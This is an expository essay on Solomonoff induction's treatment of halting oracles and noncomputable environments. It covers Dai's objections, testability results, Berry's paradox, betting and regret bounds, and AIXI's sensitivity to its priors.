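M assigns probabilities to strings of observations, so the complaint must be about some set of strings. Suppose the scientists ask the box an endless, fixed list of halting questions. M gives the full record of correct answers probability zero, because its loss on that record grows without limit. Every forecaster in the mixture does too, because if any gave the record a positive probability, M would as well.

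A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* replied that people only ever see finite records, each of which M gives a positive probability, and that if quantum mechanics is truly random, the probability of everything seen so far shrinks towards zero anyway. The comparison with quantum randomness is only partly right. Any particular endless run of coin tosses has probability zero, but the mixture includes the coin's law, which keeps a share of the weight. The mixture includes no corresponding law for the oracle.

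Finite records show that the AI in Dai's story was wrong to attribute the box's success to luck. Suppose that a 200-bit program, with the right number of halting programs written into it, prints the 8,760 correct answers from the first year. A fair-coin forecaster gives that record a probability of 2^−8760, so the program outweighs the coin forecaster by a factor of at least about 2^8560. Luck is a better explanation under M only if the scientists ask about thresholds for Ω, because M can't beat the coin forecaster by more than a constant factor on those answers.

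The commenter also argued that M assigns no probability to whether the device is an oracle, because that isn't a claim about observations. This is reasonable for what happens inside the box, but "the box will never make a mistake on this list" is a claim about the record, and M assigns it probability zero however long the box has been right. M's loss on the list grows by about one bit each time the list doubles in length. If that growth were smooth, then after a year without a mistake M would assign a probability of 99.7% to another day without one, 50% to another year, 9% to another decade and zero to the box never making one. The counter that adds one to each symbol's count gives the same figures for further 1s after 8,760 of them. M avoids this problem with 1s because a short program prints them forever, but no program prints all the halting answers.

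### The persuaded reasoner in the mixture

An argument Yudkowsky made in 2009 suggests another reply. If someone convinced that the box is a halting oracle makes forecasts by a computable process, that process is already in M's mixture. So if trusting the box leads to better forecasts, M shifts weight towards the processes that rely on it.

This is right about forecasts, but it doesn't show that M can believe in an oracle. The weight M gives to a person's process reflects how well that process has predicted the data. M might predict with near certainty that the person will say "this box is an oracle", just as a historian can predict what an astrologer will say without agreeing. Similarly, if one program in the mixture derived its forecasts from axioms about oracles and another read the same forecasts from a table, the data could never favour one over the other.

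Belief in the oracle doesn't help much in predicting the box's own answers either. On the fixed list, every computable predictor that believes in the oracle does far worse than M in the long run, however strong its belief.

### Programs that pass every test

Any finite set of correct answers is consistent with an ordinary program. Let T be the longest running time of any program in the questions that eventually halts. An imitation that runs every program in the questions for T steps, and answers "never halts" for those still running, gives the same answers as a true oracle. The imitation may need far more than an hour on any machine on Earth, but M does not penalize long running times, and a quick answer shows only that the aliens' hardware is fast.

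The scientists can rule out any time limit they can name. To rule out a limit of 2↑↑↑5 steps, they write a program that counts past that number and then stops, so they know it halts without running it. A single question about this program is enough, because an imitation with that limit will wrongly output "never halts". An imitation with a large enough limit will still give the right answer.

A single imitation can even pass every test that people could check. Suppose the scientists accept a "halts" answer only if they can run the program to its end, or prove that it halts from some standard axioms in fewer than 2^1000 symbols. The imitation can go through all proofs of that length, run every program that they show to halt, and use the longest running time as its limit for deciding whether a program halts. It can also cover direct runs by using a limit of at least 2^1000 steps. If the axioms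 never prove a false claim about halting, the imitation agrees with a true oracle on every answer the scientists could confirm. It is only a little longer than the axioms.

Cleverer questioning doesn't help. Suppose the scientists randomize their questions, adapt them to earlier answers, and accept or reject the box after a fixed number of rounds. Given enough time, an ordinary program that contains their procedure could work through every possible exchange and pick the answers most likely to win acceptance, so it would pass at least as often as a true oracle.

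So the checks can't change the odds between a true oracle and an imitation that passes all of them. Someone who starts out thinking the oracle a thousand times more probable will still think so after a century of tests. That starting point may be reasonable, since "it reports whether the program halts" is a simpler description than a time limit drawn from 2^1000 symbols of proof. But M measures simplicity by program length, and no program fits the first description.

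### What the believer gets right

Suppose the box is genuine, and a person is 99% sure that it will answer all of next year's questions correctly. On the smooth figures above, M gives the correct string of answers a probability of about 50%. To forecast the answers themselves, the person would have to divide the 99% among particular strings without knowing which is correct, so the apparent advantage of about one bit over M doesn't show that the person forecasts the answers better. The forecast "the next symbol is certain to be the next digit of Ω" has the same difficulty.

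The believer is therefore more accurate than M about the box, but only on claims that only another oracle could verify. On anything people can check, the believer outperforms M by at most a constant number of bits. Whether that still counts as a failure of M depends on whether induction should produce true theories or good forecasts. Dai wanted true theories as well as good forecasts, and asked in 2012 whether Solomonoff induction might be "good enough" in practice without them.

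### A theory whose predictions no program can derive

A scientist with an ordinary computer can sometimes settle on the truth about a noncomputable theory. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, start from a simple picture of science in which a scientist derives a theory's predictions one at a time and compares them with the data. If that were the only way to test a theory, a program could test only theories whose predictions it could compute.

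A hypothesis can be treated as the set of endless data streams on which it is true. A test method reads more and more of the actual stream and at each stage answers "true", "false" or "no verdict yet". It must meet its standard on every possible stream.

| Standard | If the hypothesis is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with certainty | Its first verdict is "true" | Its first verdict, if any, is "false" |
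| Refutation with certainty | Its first verdict, if any, is "true" | Its first verdict is "false" |
| Verification in the limit | It settles on "true" | It never settles on "true" |
| Refutation in the limit | It never settles on "false" | It settles on "false" |

A method decides a hypothesis, with certainty or in the limit, if it both verifies and refutes it in that sense.

Kelly and Schulte prove that a program can refute in the limit, but not verify in the limit, the hypothesis that the box answers every question on the fixed list correctly. The testing program checks the "halts" answers in order, running each listed program until it stops. It outputs "true" briefly each time it confirms an answer and "false" the rest of the time. If a "halts" answer is wrong, the listed program never stops, so the output stays "false". The output also stays "false" once a program labelled "never halts"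 stops. If the box is always right, the output keeps returning to "true" but never settles there.

Verification in the limit would make the halting problem solvable. Suppose that a method outputs "true" at every stage after the hundredth answer on the correct record, and never settles on "true" for any other record. A program could then generate all possible records and discard each one on which the method outputs anything else after that point. It would eventually discard every wrong record and be left with the correct answers.

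If the box also gives the exact number of steps the program takes whenever it says "halts", anyone can detect a wrong "halts" by running the program for that many steps, and a wrong "never halts" by running the program until it stops. A scientist who keeps checking, and calls the box correct until a check fails, will eventually settle on the right verdict whether or not the box is correct, even though no program can compute all of a correct box's answers.

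This is a simplified version of Kelly and Schulte's construction, in which every observation contains a number that lets a program check it. In their own, much stronger example, even a program with a halting oracle couldn't derive the predictions, nor could one with an oracle for whether those programs halt, and so on through every finite level. The construction works only if each observation contains the whole number. If a box printed running times digit by digit, it could start one and never finish it, and no finite record would prove the box wrong.

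Kelly and Schulte also show that a Bayesian method can't match the computable scientist on their example if a formula of ordinary arithmetic can define the method's probabilities, as one can for normalised M. A Bayesian has to give a hypothesis probability zero as soon as the data contradict it, even if no finite computation on those data would reveal the contradiction, whereas the computable scientist can wait for more data. The Bayesian method fails in this way only on a set of data streams to which it initially gave total probability zero. Kelly and Schulte leave readers to decide whether demanding success on those streams is too strict.

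Those streams are the ones that matter for Dai's complaint. With a box that states running times, a very simple program ends up right about the oracle and M never does. But the program has no deadline for settling on its answer, because there is no computable limit on how long a mistake can stay hidden. At any given time, the scientist who says "true" can't tell a true oracle from an imitation that nobody has caught yet.

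### Two entangled players

Quantum physics might allow a faster check of the answer "halts". *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a verifier with an ordinary computer could do this by questioning two players who share entangled particles but can't communicate. For any program, the verifier can quickly construct a game that the players have a strategy to win every time if the program halts. If it doesn't halt, no strategy wins more than half the time, so the chance of 20 wins in a row is at most about one in a million. The verifier's task takes no longer even if the program runs for 2↑↑↑5 steps, although the players then need a vast amount of entanglement. The players don't need an oracle, because with enough time they could run the program themselves.

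The same kind of game can't confirm that a program never halts. A computer can search through the players' strategies, using larger and larger entangled systems, and will eventually find a good one if it exists. If good strategies existed exactly when a program never halts, the search would confirm in finite time that such a program never halts. Running the search alongside the program would then solve the halting problem.

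Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, shows that this depends on the mathematical model of entanglement. The usual model gives each player a separate quantum system. In the commuting-operator model, both players measure one shared system, and the order of their measurements must make no difference. Under that model, the players can convince the verifier that a program never halts, but no game of this kind works for showing that a program halts. Lin notes that an experiment could in theory distinguish the models, but the known game for doing so is impractical, with question and answer sets of around 10^20 elements.

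### The next stronger device

One repair is to base the mixture on programs that can consult a halting oracle, which gives the aliens' box a positive probability. But Dai pointed out that the new mixture gives probability zero to a device that solves the halting problem for those programs, and a still stronger mixture gives probability zero to a device that solves it for its own programs.

Each step of the repair adds little loss. Someone who averages M with its oracle-equipped version, giving the oracle-equipped version 1% of the weight, loses at most 0.015 bits more than M alone and at most 6.6 bits more than the oracle-equipped version. They could also reserve some weight for the next level and the one after that, but no such list of levels includes everything that people can imagine the aliens selling.

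Dai tried to cover all the levels at once by weighting objects according to the length of their shortest description in set theory, including descriptions no program could follow. This fails for a device that correctly decides every statement of set theory. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. The device's behaviour therefore has no description in set theory, so it gets probability zero.

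One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* thought zero was the right probability for such a device. If it could decide every truth about its own universe, someone could ask whether it would answer "no" to that very question, and either answer would be wrong. Dai replied that the device has to decide only the sentences of one formal logic, none of which mentions the device. A halting oracle avoids contradiction in a similar way, by answering only for programs that can't consult it. Dai's reply seems to work, so logical impossibility doesn't justify assigning zero.

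Another commenter proposed that if such a device were found, people should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. Scientists probably would do something like this, but it amounts to choosing new starting weights after seeing the evidence, which Bayes' rule does not provide for.

### Berry's paradox

In 2009 Dai gave a more general argument that no probability distribution can be truly universal. The argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words". This phrase seems to define the number in only twelve words.

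Let P be any probability distribution over strings, and let x be the first string to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3, where 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. This definition is a short description of x, so a distribution that favours simple strings should give x a reasonable probability, but P gives it less than 1/3↑↑↑3.

On a smaller scale, suppose that P gives each whole number n from 1 upwards a probability of 2^−n. The first number with a probability below 1 in 10^100 is 333. A program of perhaps 200 bits could find it from the definition of P, so a universal distribution should give 333 a probability of at least about 1 in 10^60. P gives it much less than that, so P is not universal.

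The argument is less damaging to M, because the description of x is not a program. To find x, someone has to show that M's value for it stays below the threshold, and approximating M from below can never show that. A commenter raised this objection to the version Dai posted in 2012. Dai replied that noncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

The aliens' box is a device of this kind, for less extreme thresholds. Its owner can build a string one digit at a time, keeping M's probability for the first n digits at or below 2^−n. After n digits, the owner asks whether M's probability for the string followed by a 0 exceeds 2^−(n+1). Like the threshold questions about Ω, this is a halting question. If the answer is "halts", the owner adds a 1, and otherwise a 0. The probabilities of the two continuations add up to at most 2^−n, so they can't both exceed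 2^−(n+1).

After 1,000 questions, or about six weeks, the owner has a string to which M gives a probability of at most 2^−1000. Anyone who can refer to the box can describe the string in a few lines. Without an oracle, though, the string is as unpredictable as coin tosses, and by the regret bound no computable forecaster with a short program predicts it much better than M does. Dai's argument therefore shows that M misses some simple patterns, if a description that no program can follow counts as simple, but it doesn't show that a person would have predicted them.

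### Dominance and the replies

Demski asked whether the paradox depends on tying probability to description length. Dai replied with a version that uses only dominance. For each n, it considers the first string to which P gives a probability below 1/3↑↑↑n. A rival distribution, P′, gives that string a probability of 1/3^n and scales P down everywhere else so that the total is one. For n = 2, the threshold is 1 in 7.6 trillion and P′ gives the string 1/9, at least 847 billion times as much as P does. This ratio grows without limit as n increases. Dominance requires P to give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability P′ gives it, so P doesn't dominate P′.

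Defining P′ may require a slightly richer language than defining P. In Tarski's hierarchy of languages, each language can define truth for the one below it, and Dai noted that P′ is at most one level above P. Every definable distribution therefore fails to dominate some other definable distribution.

Demski first responded that a distribution meant to cover every definable rival would have to refer to all the levels at once, so no level could define it, and "the first string to which it gives less than 1/3↑↑↑3" would not be well defined either. Dai objected that any particular candidate was still easy to refute. Demski agreed. He thought the standard treatments of paradoxes about truth would carry over to this one, but he wasn't satisfied with those treatments.

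Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff induction aims only to match computable forecasters. He didn't refute Dai's argument but denied that it matters for prediction. When P is M, the rival P′ is not computable, so M never had to dominate it. Demski added that anyone who wants a better ideal would have to approximate it on a computer, and the approximation would be a computable forecaster, which can't beat M by more than a constant. He said they could still ask for additional properties, such as explicit recognition of a halting oracle when there is enough evidence for one. That seems the fairest way to put Dai's demand, since it identifies something M lacks without implying that M predicts badly.

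Dai also looked for a counterpart of M in logic, and suggested a language containing all truths that computable minds can prove. Demski answered that this would include every truth that can be stated in finitely many words, because each is an axiom of some trivial logic. The hard part is knowing which axioms are true. M likewise includes a program for every finite string, but the data eliminate the programs that print the wrong symbols. If a program never halts, no data could eliminate the false axiom that it will halt some day.

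## Bets and decisions in a noncomputable world

A good log-loss score doesn't guarantee good choices. In the sequence that Dai built to defeat M, every symbol is the one to which M gives the lower probability. M's best guess is therefore wrong in each of the first 10,000 rounds, while at least one of the constant guesses, "always 0" or "always 1", is wrong at most 5,000 times. Yet M's log loss is almost the same as that of a fair-coin forecaster, which gives each symbol probability one half and so loses 10,000 bits. M loses at least that much, because it never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half, and at most 10,010 bits if the fair-coin forecaster takes 10 bits to describe.

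Someone who bets a dollar at even odds on M's guess in each of the 10,000 rounds loses $10,000. The choice of bet depends only on whether M's probability is above or below one half, whereas log loss is almost the same for 0.5001 and 0.4999. By M's own probabilities, the expected profit from all the bets was less than $7. Someone who bet only when the expected profit was at least a cent would have placed fewer than 700 of them.

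A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* thought it was best to treat such a sequence as random, since M's probabilities approach 50%. That is good advice for people who can decline to bet, but in many decisions they have to choose.

The same trick works wherever a decision flips at some probability. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives an example with these losses:

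| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

The umbrella is the better choice if the probability of rain is above 1/8. Suppose it rains exactly when M's probability is below 1/8. M's user then wears sunglasses on every rainy day and carries an umbrella on every sunny one. M's log loss is at least that of a forecaster that always predicts 1/8. If the share of rainy days stayed away from 1/8, a forecaster that used the share of rainy days so far would therefore beat M by more than the regret bound allows. So in the long run it rains on about 125 days in every 1,000. Over 1,000 days, M's user loses about 212, while someone who always carries an umbrella or always wears sunglasses loses about 125.

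The weather doesn't have to react to anyone. M's predictions follow from the past symbols alone, so the whole sequence could exist in advance.

### Error counts in a computable world

If the data follow a computable sequence to which Solomonoff's predictor M gives a weight of 2^−20, M's total loss is at most 20 bits. M loses at least one bit on each wrong guess, so it makes at most 20 wrong guesses. This bound doesn't apply to sequences that no computable law produces.

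For random data, Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't settle the matter so directly, because it bounds squared differences between probabilities. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001), Hutter noted that it left open whether M could make infinitely many errors where a predictor that knew the true law would make finitely many. Hutter's own theorem rules that out. Let E be the expected number of errors of a predictor that knows the true law, and w the law's weight in the mixture. Then:

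M's extra expected errors ≤ 2 · ln(1/w) + 2 · √(E · ln(1/w))

If the informed predictor makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds and w is 2^−20, M makes at most about 102 more errors than it does. Hutter proves a bound of the same form for any losses between 0 and 1, including those in the umbrella example. Both results require a true law that M dominates.

In a noncomputable world, the log-loss bound still limits M's errors when a rival is almost always right. Suppose the rival errs in 1% of 10,000 rounds. A forecaster that gives each of the rival's guesses a probability of 99% has a log loss of about 808 bits. M's loss is at most about 808 bits plus a constant, so M's best guess is wrong in at most about 8% of rounds. If the rival errs in 10% of rounds, the limit rises to 47%, and if it errs in 50%, the limit reaches 100% and no longer restricts M's errors.

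### Choosing at random

Any predictor that always makes a definite guess shares M's weakness, because a sequence can contradict every guess. Hutter and Poland (2005) conclude in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* that the predictor has to randomise.

Choosing each symbol with the probability that M gives it would work on Dai's sequence, with about 5,000 expected errors, but it is not enough in general. If M has learned that a coin comes up 1 on 90% of tosses, this method errs 18% of the time, whereas always guessing 1 errs 10% of the time.

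A better method keeps a separate weight for each forecaster and bases it on errors instead of log loss. Before each round, the learner picks a forecaster at random, in proportion to the current weights, and copies its guess. After the round, the learner multiplies the weight of every forecaster that was wrong by e^−η, where η is a fixed learning rate. Against a rival whose starting weight is w, the standard bound over n rounds is:

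extra expected errors ≤ ln(1/w)/η + n · η/8

The first term comes from the time it takes to find a good forecaster, and the second comes from reacting to luck. A larger η reduces the first and increases the second. The best η gives a bound of √(n · ln(1/w)/2). For 10,000 rounds and a rival of weight 2^−20, the best η is about 0.105, so each error removes about a tenth of a forecaster's weight. On average, the learner then makes at most 263 more errors than the rival.

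A learner that chooses its predictions at random can limit its expected errors even if an adversary knows its probabilities, as long as the adversary can't foresee the random choices. If "always 0" and "always 1" each have a weight of at least 2^−20, the adversary can cause at most 5,263 expected errors in 10,000 rounds. If it could foresee every choice, it could cause 10,000.

| Rival's errors | Limit for M's best guess | Limit for the randomised learner |
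|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 47% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 81% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 52.6% |

The figures for M leave out a constant, and all of them are for 10,000 rounds.

This approach comes from the literature on prediction with expert advice, which Hutter traces to Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Vladimir Vovk. It makes no assumption about where the data come from. The formula above requires the learner to know the number of rounds in advance. Hutter and Poland remove that requirement and allow infinitely many forecasters, which can include every computable one, with any starting weights. Their learner penalizes each forecaster for a low starting weight, adds a random bonus, and then follows the one with the best adjusted record. In the same example, their simplest bound is about 1,590 extra errors, and it also grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

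No learner can guarantee a fixed limit on how many more errors it makes than the best rule. Over 10,000 fair coin tosses, every predictor makes 5,000 errors on average, while whichever of "always 0" and "always 1" does better on each record averages about 4,960. So every learner, even one with a halting oracle, makes 40 more errors than the better of those two rules on at least one record.

Constant regret is still possible when a compromise between forecasts scores better than the forecasts do on average. Under squared error, forecasts of 0 and 1 have an average loss of one half, whereas a forecast halfway between them loses only a quarter. A learner can use this by multiplying each forecaster's weight by e to the power of minus half its squared error and announcing the weighted average. On any data, the learner's total squared error exceeds a forecaster's by at most 2 · ln(1/w), where w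 is that forecaster's starting weight. For a weight of 2^−20, this is about 28. Compromise helps in a similar way under log loss. It doesn't help when the score counts errors, because someone who chooses at random between two guesses is wrong exactly as often as the guesses are on average.

### Another 0 will come

Yudkowsky was not very concerned about the number of wrong guesses. In reply to Dai, he suggested that accurate probabilities should normally lead to good decisions unless the environment is an adversary more intelligent than the predictor, and he asked for a more natural example.

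Dai had already proposed one in 2008, using the busy beaver function BB(n), the largest number of steps that a simple machine with n internal states can run before halting. The sequence consists of BB(1) 1s followed by a 0, then BB(2) 1s followed by a 0, and so on. At each point, a predictor gives the probability that another 0 will ever appear. During the long runs of 1s, M's probability falls arbitrarily close to zero. Dai argued that a human mathematician would recognise that the sequence might be noncomputable and would keep the probability above some fixed level.

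The mathematician is right that another 0 will come, but that doesn't mean they predict the symbols better. The counter that adds one to each symbol's count is also certain of another 0, because its probabilities for a 0 fall too slowly to have a finite sum. Yet the sixth run is longer than 2↑↑↑5 symbols, and the counter's loss on it exceeds the logarithm of 2↑↑↑5, which is itself an enormous tower of powers. M's loss on the whole record through the end of that run is at most about 58 bits plus a constant, because a program can contain the right six-state machine and compute all six run lengths from it.

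Someone who relies on M's low probability can still lose money. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar when the next 0 appears. Once M's probability that the ticket will pay falls below 1%, someone who follows M will sell it for a cent. The mathematician can buy one in every such run and always collects. This is a fault in the probabilities M assigns to the distant future, although the buyer has to wait for a busy beaver machine to halt each time.

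### The betting game

In 2009 Dai turned the example into a game with a bet in every round. The runs of 1s now have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^−100.

After the first few runs, always taking the tiny safe payment is best, because the next 0 is so far away that the payments add up to far more than 1. A person can prove this without knowing when the next 0 will come. M's user takes the risky bet whenever M's probability for a 0 is above 2^−100, which happens in rounds whose numbers have a short description. If the last run had length B, these include rounds 2B and 3B² + 4. In late runs, the position of the next 0 takes more than 100 bits to describe, even given the earlier lengths, so all these risky bets fail. Each one loses the user a safe payment of 2^−100, and the total shortfall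 grows without limit. Dai concluded that M does "infinitely worse" than a computable player.

The shortfall is infinite only when summed over the whole game. Let p be M's probability for a 0 in a round where M's user wrongly bets on it. The user gives up 2^−100, which is less than p, and M's log loss in that round is at least 1.44 × p bits. Over any stretch of the game, the user therefore gives up at most 0.69 through wrong bets on 0 for each bit of M's log loss. By the end of the run of length BB(8), a generous allowance for M's total log loss is 1,000 bits. On that allowance, the user has given up at most 693, in fewer than 10^33 of the more than 2↑↑↑5 rounds. The shares of rounds and winnings lost are both far too small to matter.

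Dai anticipated the objection that M's user rarely loses, and offered a slower-growing sequence. Each run's length is the smallest whole number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier lengths. There are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of up to 100 bits, so no run is longer than 2^101.

This change weakens the case for the safe bet, which now earns at most about 2 per run, while always betting on 0 earns 1. The change also brings back the adversary. M gives a position a low probability when its description is long, so M's user first stops betting on 0 at roughly the first position that takes more than 100 bits to describe.

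The match is exact if each 0 comes in the first round where M gives 0 a probability of 2^−100 or less. M's user then bets on 0 in every round except the one where it occurs, and earns only 2^−100 per run. Always betting on 0 earns 1 per run, and always taking the safe payment earns about the same in the long run, for the same reason that it rained on an eighth of the days. M's user misses almost all of these earnings, but only because the sequence is built from M's own probabilities. A randomised learner would eventually do better, although at a weight of 2^−20 its guarantee is uninformative until the game has lasted more than 10^61 rounds.

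The fast game is more natural, and someone using M loses a negligible share in it. The payoffs contribute to the problem in both games, because a safe payment of 2^−100 makes the decision depend on whether a probability is just above or just below 2^−100. That difference barely changes the log loss when the symbol is a 1.

### Probabilities that nobody can compute

Dai claimed more broadly that a computable reasoner doesn't have to use computable probabilities. Someone might define a probability that no program can calculate and still prove that choice A has a higher expected payoff than choice B. In the betting game, the person's distribution gives each actual symbol a probability of 1. They can prove that "always bet on 1" beats "always bet on 0" even though they can't compute the distribution.

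Dai's earlier example was less convincing, because someone using M would take the same bet. In the example, a person who gives a 0 a probability of 1/BB(100) would receive BB(101) for guessing 0 correctly, and can see that the bet is worth taking without calculating either number. After a million 1s, M still gives a 0 a probability of at least about one in a trillion, up to a constant factor, and multiplying that by BB(101) gives an enormous expected payoff.

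Yudkowsky asked in reply how a computable decision procedure could be decisively better than M at choosing without being decisively better at predicting. Demski suggested that Dai's reasoner has an incompletely specified distribution and that its logic can prove only some facts about that distribution. He found it hard to see how such a reasoner would act when the payoff itself is unknown.

Dai answered that a proof of which choice is better is enough. This seems right, and the betting game is an example. Dai also admitted that for some pairs of choices the reasoner couldn't prove which was better, and that handling them would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai didn't have. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses a similar idea. It is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai would have preferred a machine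 that also looks for likely improvements.

However, if the reasoner is computable, so is the reasoner's strategy. A learner that randomises among all computable strategies therefore includes it, even if the reasoner chose it by appealing to numbers that no program can compute. When payoffs are bounded and bets don't affect later data, the strategy's average advantage over the learner shrinks towards zero. Beliefs that no program can compute can help a computable reasoner find a good strategy sooner, but they can't provide a lasting average advantage over every such learner.

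### When choices change the data

These guarantees all compare choices made on the same record. If an agent's actions affect what happens next, it will see a different record from the one a rival would have seen, and dominance does not bound the difference.

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. Suppose each loses 0.25 if both cooperate and 0.75 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector loses nothing. The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Over 100 rounds, a player who always cooperates loses 25, and one who always defects loses about 74. But a learner that compares single rounds will prefer to defect. After 100 rounds of defecting, it will calculate that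 cooperating would have lost about 99, because it holds the opponent's moves fixed.

Poland and Hutter let the learner hand control to one strategy for several rounds in a row, so that the strategy's score reflects its effects on the opponent. In their construction, these periods lengthen slowly, first reaching two rounds at the learner's 65,536th choice and three at about its 43 millionth. The strategies can include all computer programs, and a version of the learner that cuts off slow programs is itself computable. On average, and on the history that actually occurs, the learner eventually does at least as well as any computable strategy, whether or not the environment is computable.

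At the guaranteed rate, reducing the average shortfall to a tenth of its size takes ten billion times as many rounds, though Poland and Hutter can improve that rate. The bound also includes a fixed term that depends on the strategy's weight and is about 2^11,000 for a 500-bit strategy. Poland and Hutter say their bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small sets of strategies.

More time doesn't help if a mistake is permanent. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, an agent starts in heaven and can pray or curse in each round. A single curse sends it permanently to hell, where every round brings the maximum loss. An agent without prior knowledge has no safe way to find this out. Once it is in hell, always praying would incur the same loss on the actual record, so the learner has no regret by that measure. They also consider a milder version, in which an agent in hell at round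 t can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. Their learner still ends up in hell for good because it experiments too often to complete the prayers.

Hutter's universal agent, AIXI, has the same difficulty. It chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward under a universal mixture of computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that changing the programming language behind the weights changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. The weights can affect an agent's behaviour indefinitely, however. If most of the weight is on environments in which any departure from a routine leads to permanently low reward, the agent will keep to the routine and never see the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

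Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a bad choice of weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Leike also proves that the average regret of some agents tends to zero if the environment always allows them to recover from mistakes. One such agent uses Thompson sampling, in which it picks an environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the candidates, so it doesn't cover a noncomputable world outside them.

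### Would M's user buy the box?

In Dai's story, an artificial intelligence blocks the sale of the aliens' black box because the AI assigns halting oracles probability zero. But what a buyer should pay depends on how useful they expect the box's answers to be, and M can predict their usefulness without relying on any theory of the box.

Suppose a star blinks out the digits of Ω, one each night, and a bookmaker accepts one-dollar bets on them at even odds. The bets are worth nothing to M's user without the box, but a user who has it can ask a threshold question each day and bet on the answer. M first has to learn that the blinks match the box's answers. The safest choice is the variant of M that takes those answers as given and predicts only the blinks. Hutter also prefers this variant when only some symbols need predicting. The earlier model of the aliens' sheet of digits, in which a copying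 rule starts with about a millionth of the weight, then gives the following values.

| Matches seen during the free trial | Probability of another match | Most that M's user would pay for the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.05% | 0.1 cents |
| 20 | 75% | 50 cents |
| 30 | 99.95% | 99.9 cents |

After a month's trial, M's user would pay almost the full value of each answer. Someone who initially gave the box a 10% chance of being genuine would reach that point about 17 days earlier, so M's user loses about $17 by being more cautious.

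The answers to a fixed list of halting questions would be worth very little to a user who had M itself, because M can already predict nearly all of them. They could be worth a great deal to people with ordinary computers, who can only approximate M.

The free sample matters more than the physics, because without it the decision to buy depends on the agent's starting weights, and an agent that refuses to try the box never learns what it missed. A trial doesn't remove all the risk, since a dishonest seller could supply a box that works until the sale and gives wrong answers afterwards. Paying for one answer at a time limits the loss from such a fraud to a few dollars, but no regret bound limits the loss if the buyer spends everything at once.

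## Whether the ideal predictor could exist

Every bet in these examples assumes the user knows M's exact probabilities. In a computable world nobody could know them, because no program can calculate M. In a world with halting oracles, someone could compute M, but the data could also follow laws that M's mixture leaves out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Putnam asked that a universal method of induction eventually detect every computable pattern and that a program be able to carry it out. Sterkenburg's short proof that no method does both works like the earlier argument that M isn't computable. For any computable forecaster, a program can write a sequence by always choosing the symbol the forecaster considers less likely (0 if there is a tie). The forecaster loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence, while a forecaster that contains the program that writes the sequence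 loses nothing.

The damaging sequence can be simple. For the counter that adds one to each symbol's count, it alternates between 0 and 1. The counter first gives a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the program writes 0. The counter's next probabilities for a 1 are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, so the program writes 1, 0 and 1. The alternation continues forever, and the counter loses about 1,005 bits on the first thousand symbols. Averaging the counter with a forecaster that predicts alternation fixes this failure, but the average is also a computable forecaster, so there is another computable sequence that it never learns to predict.

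Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, draws a conclusion about the size of good predictors. The program that writes the damaging sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a program of little more than 500 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be about n bits long itself, or longer. (Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it.)

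Predictors of nearly that length do exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing for ever. A predictor that contains h can run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, and then follow one that agrees with the data. For n = 1,000 it needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. No general method can find h, even with a halting oracle, because whether a program prints for ever is a harder question than whether it stops. Legg also proves that, for any set of consistent axioms, there is a limit on n beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all these sequences. Legg puts this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable axioms. If such proofs existed for large n, a short program could search for one and print the predictor, which would give a long predictor a short description.

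These results matter less for sequences that are quick to compute. One short predictor eventually gets every symbol right in any sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce within 2^n steps. After n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and follows the first one on a fixed list that matches the data. If each nth symbol took 2^n steps, a computer running 10^18 steps a second could not print the 126th symbol in a trillion years. So an ordinary computer would never have time to produce, to any great length, the patterns this predictor misses. The predictor is even slower, so people could not use it either.

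### How far M is from computable

Leike and Hutter work out exactly how hard each version of M is to calculate.

| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a whole string | Approximate it from below |
| M's prediction for the next symbol | Make guesses that eventually settle |
| Normalised M | Make guesses that eventually settle |
| M without the programs that stop printing | For some programming languages, neither |

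The last version removes the programs that print only finitely many symbols, which cause M to lose probability. It is harder to calculate than M because it requires knowing which programs print for ever.

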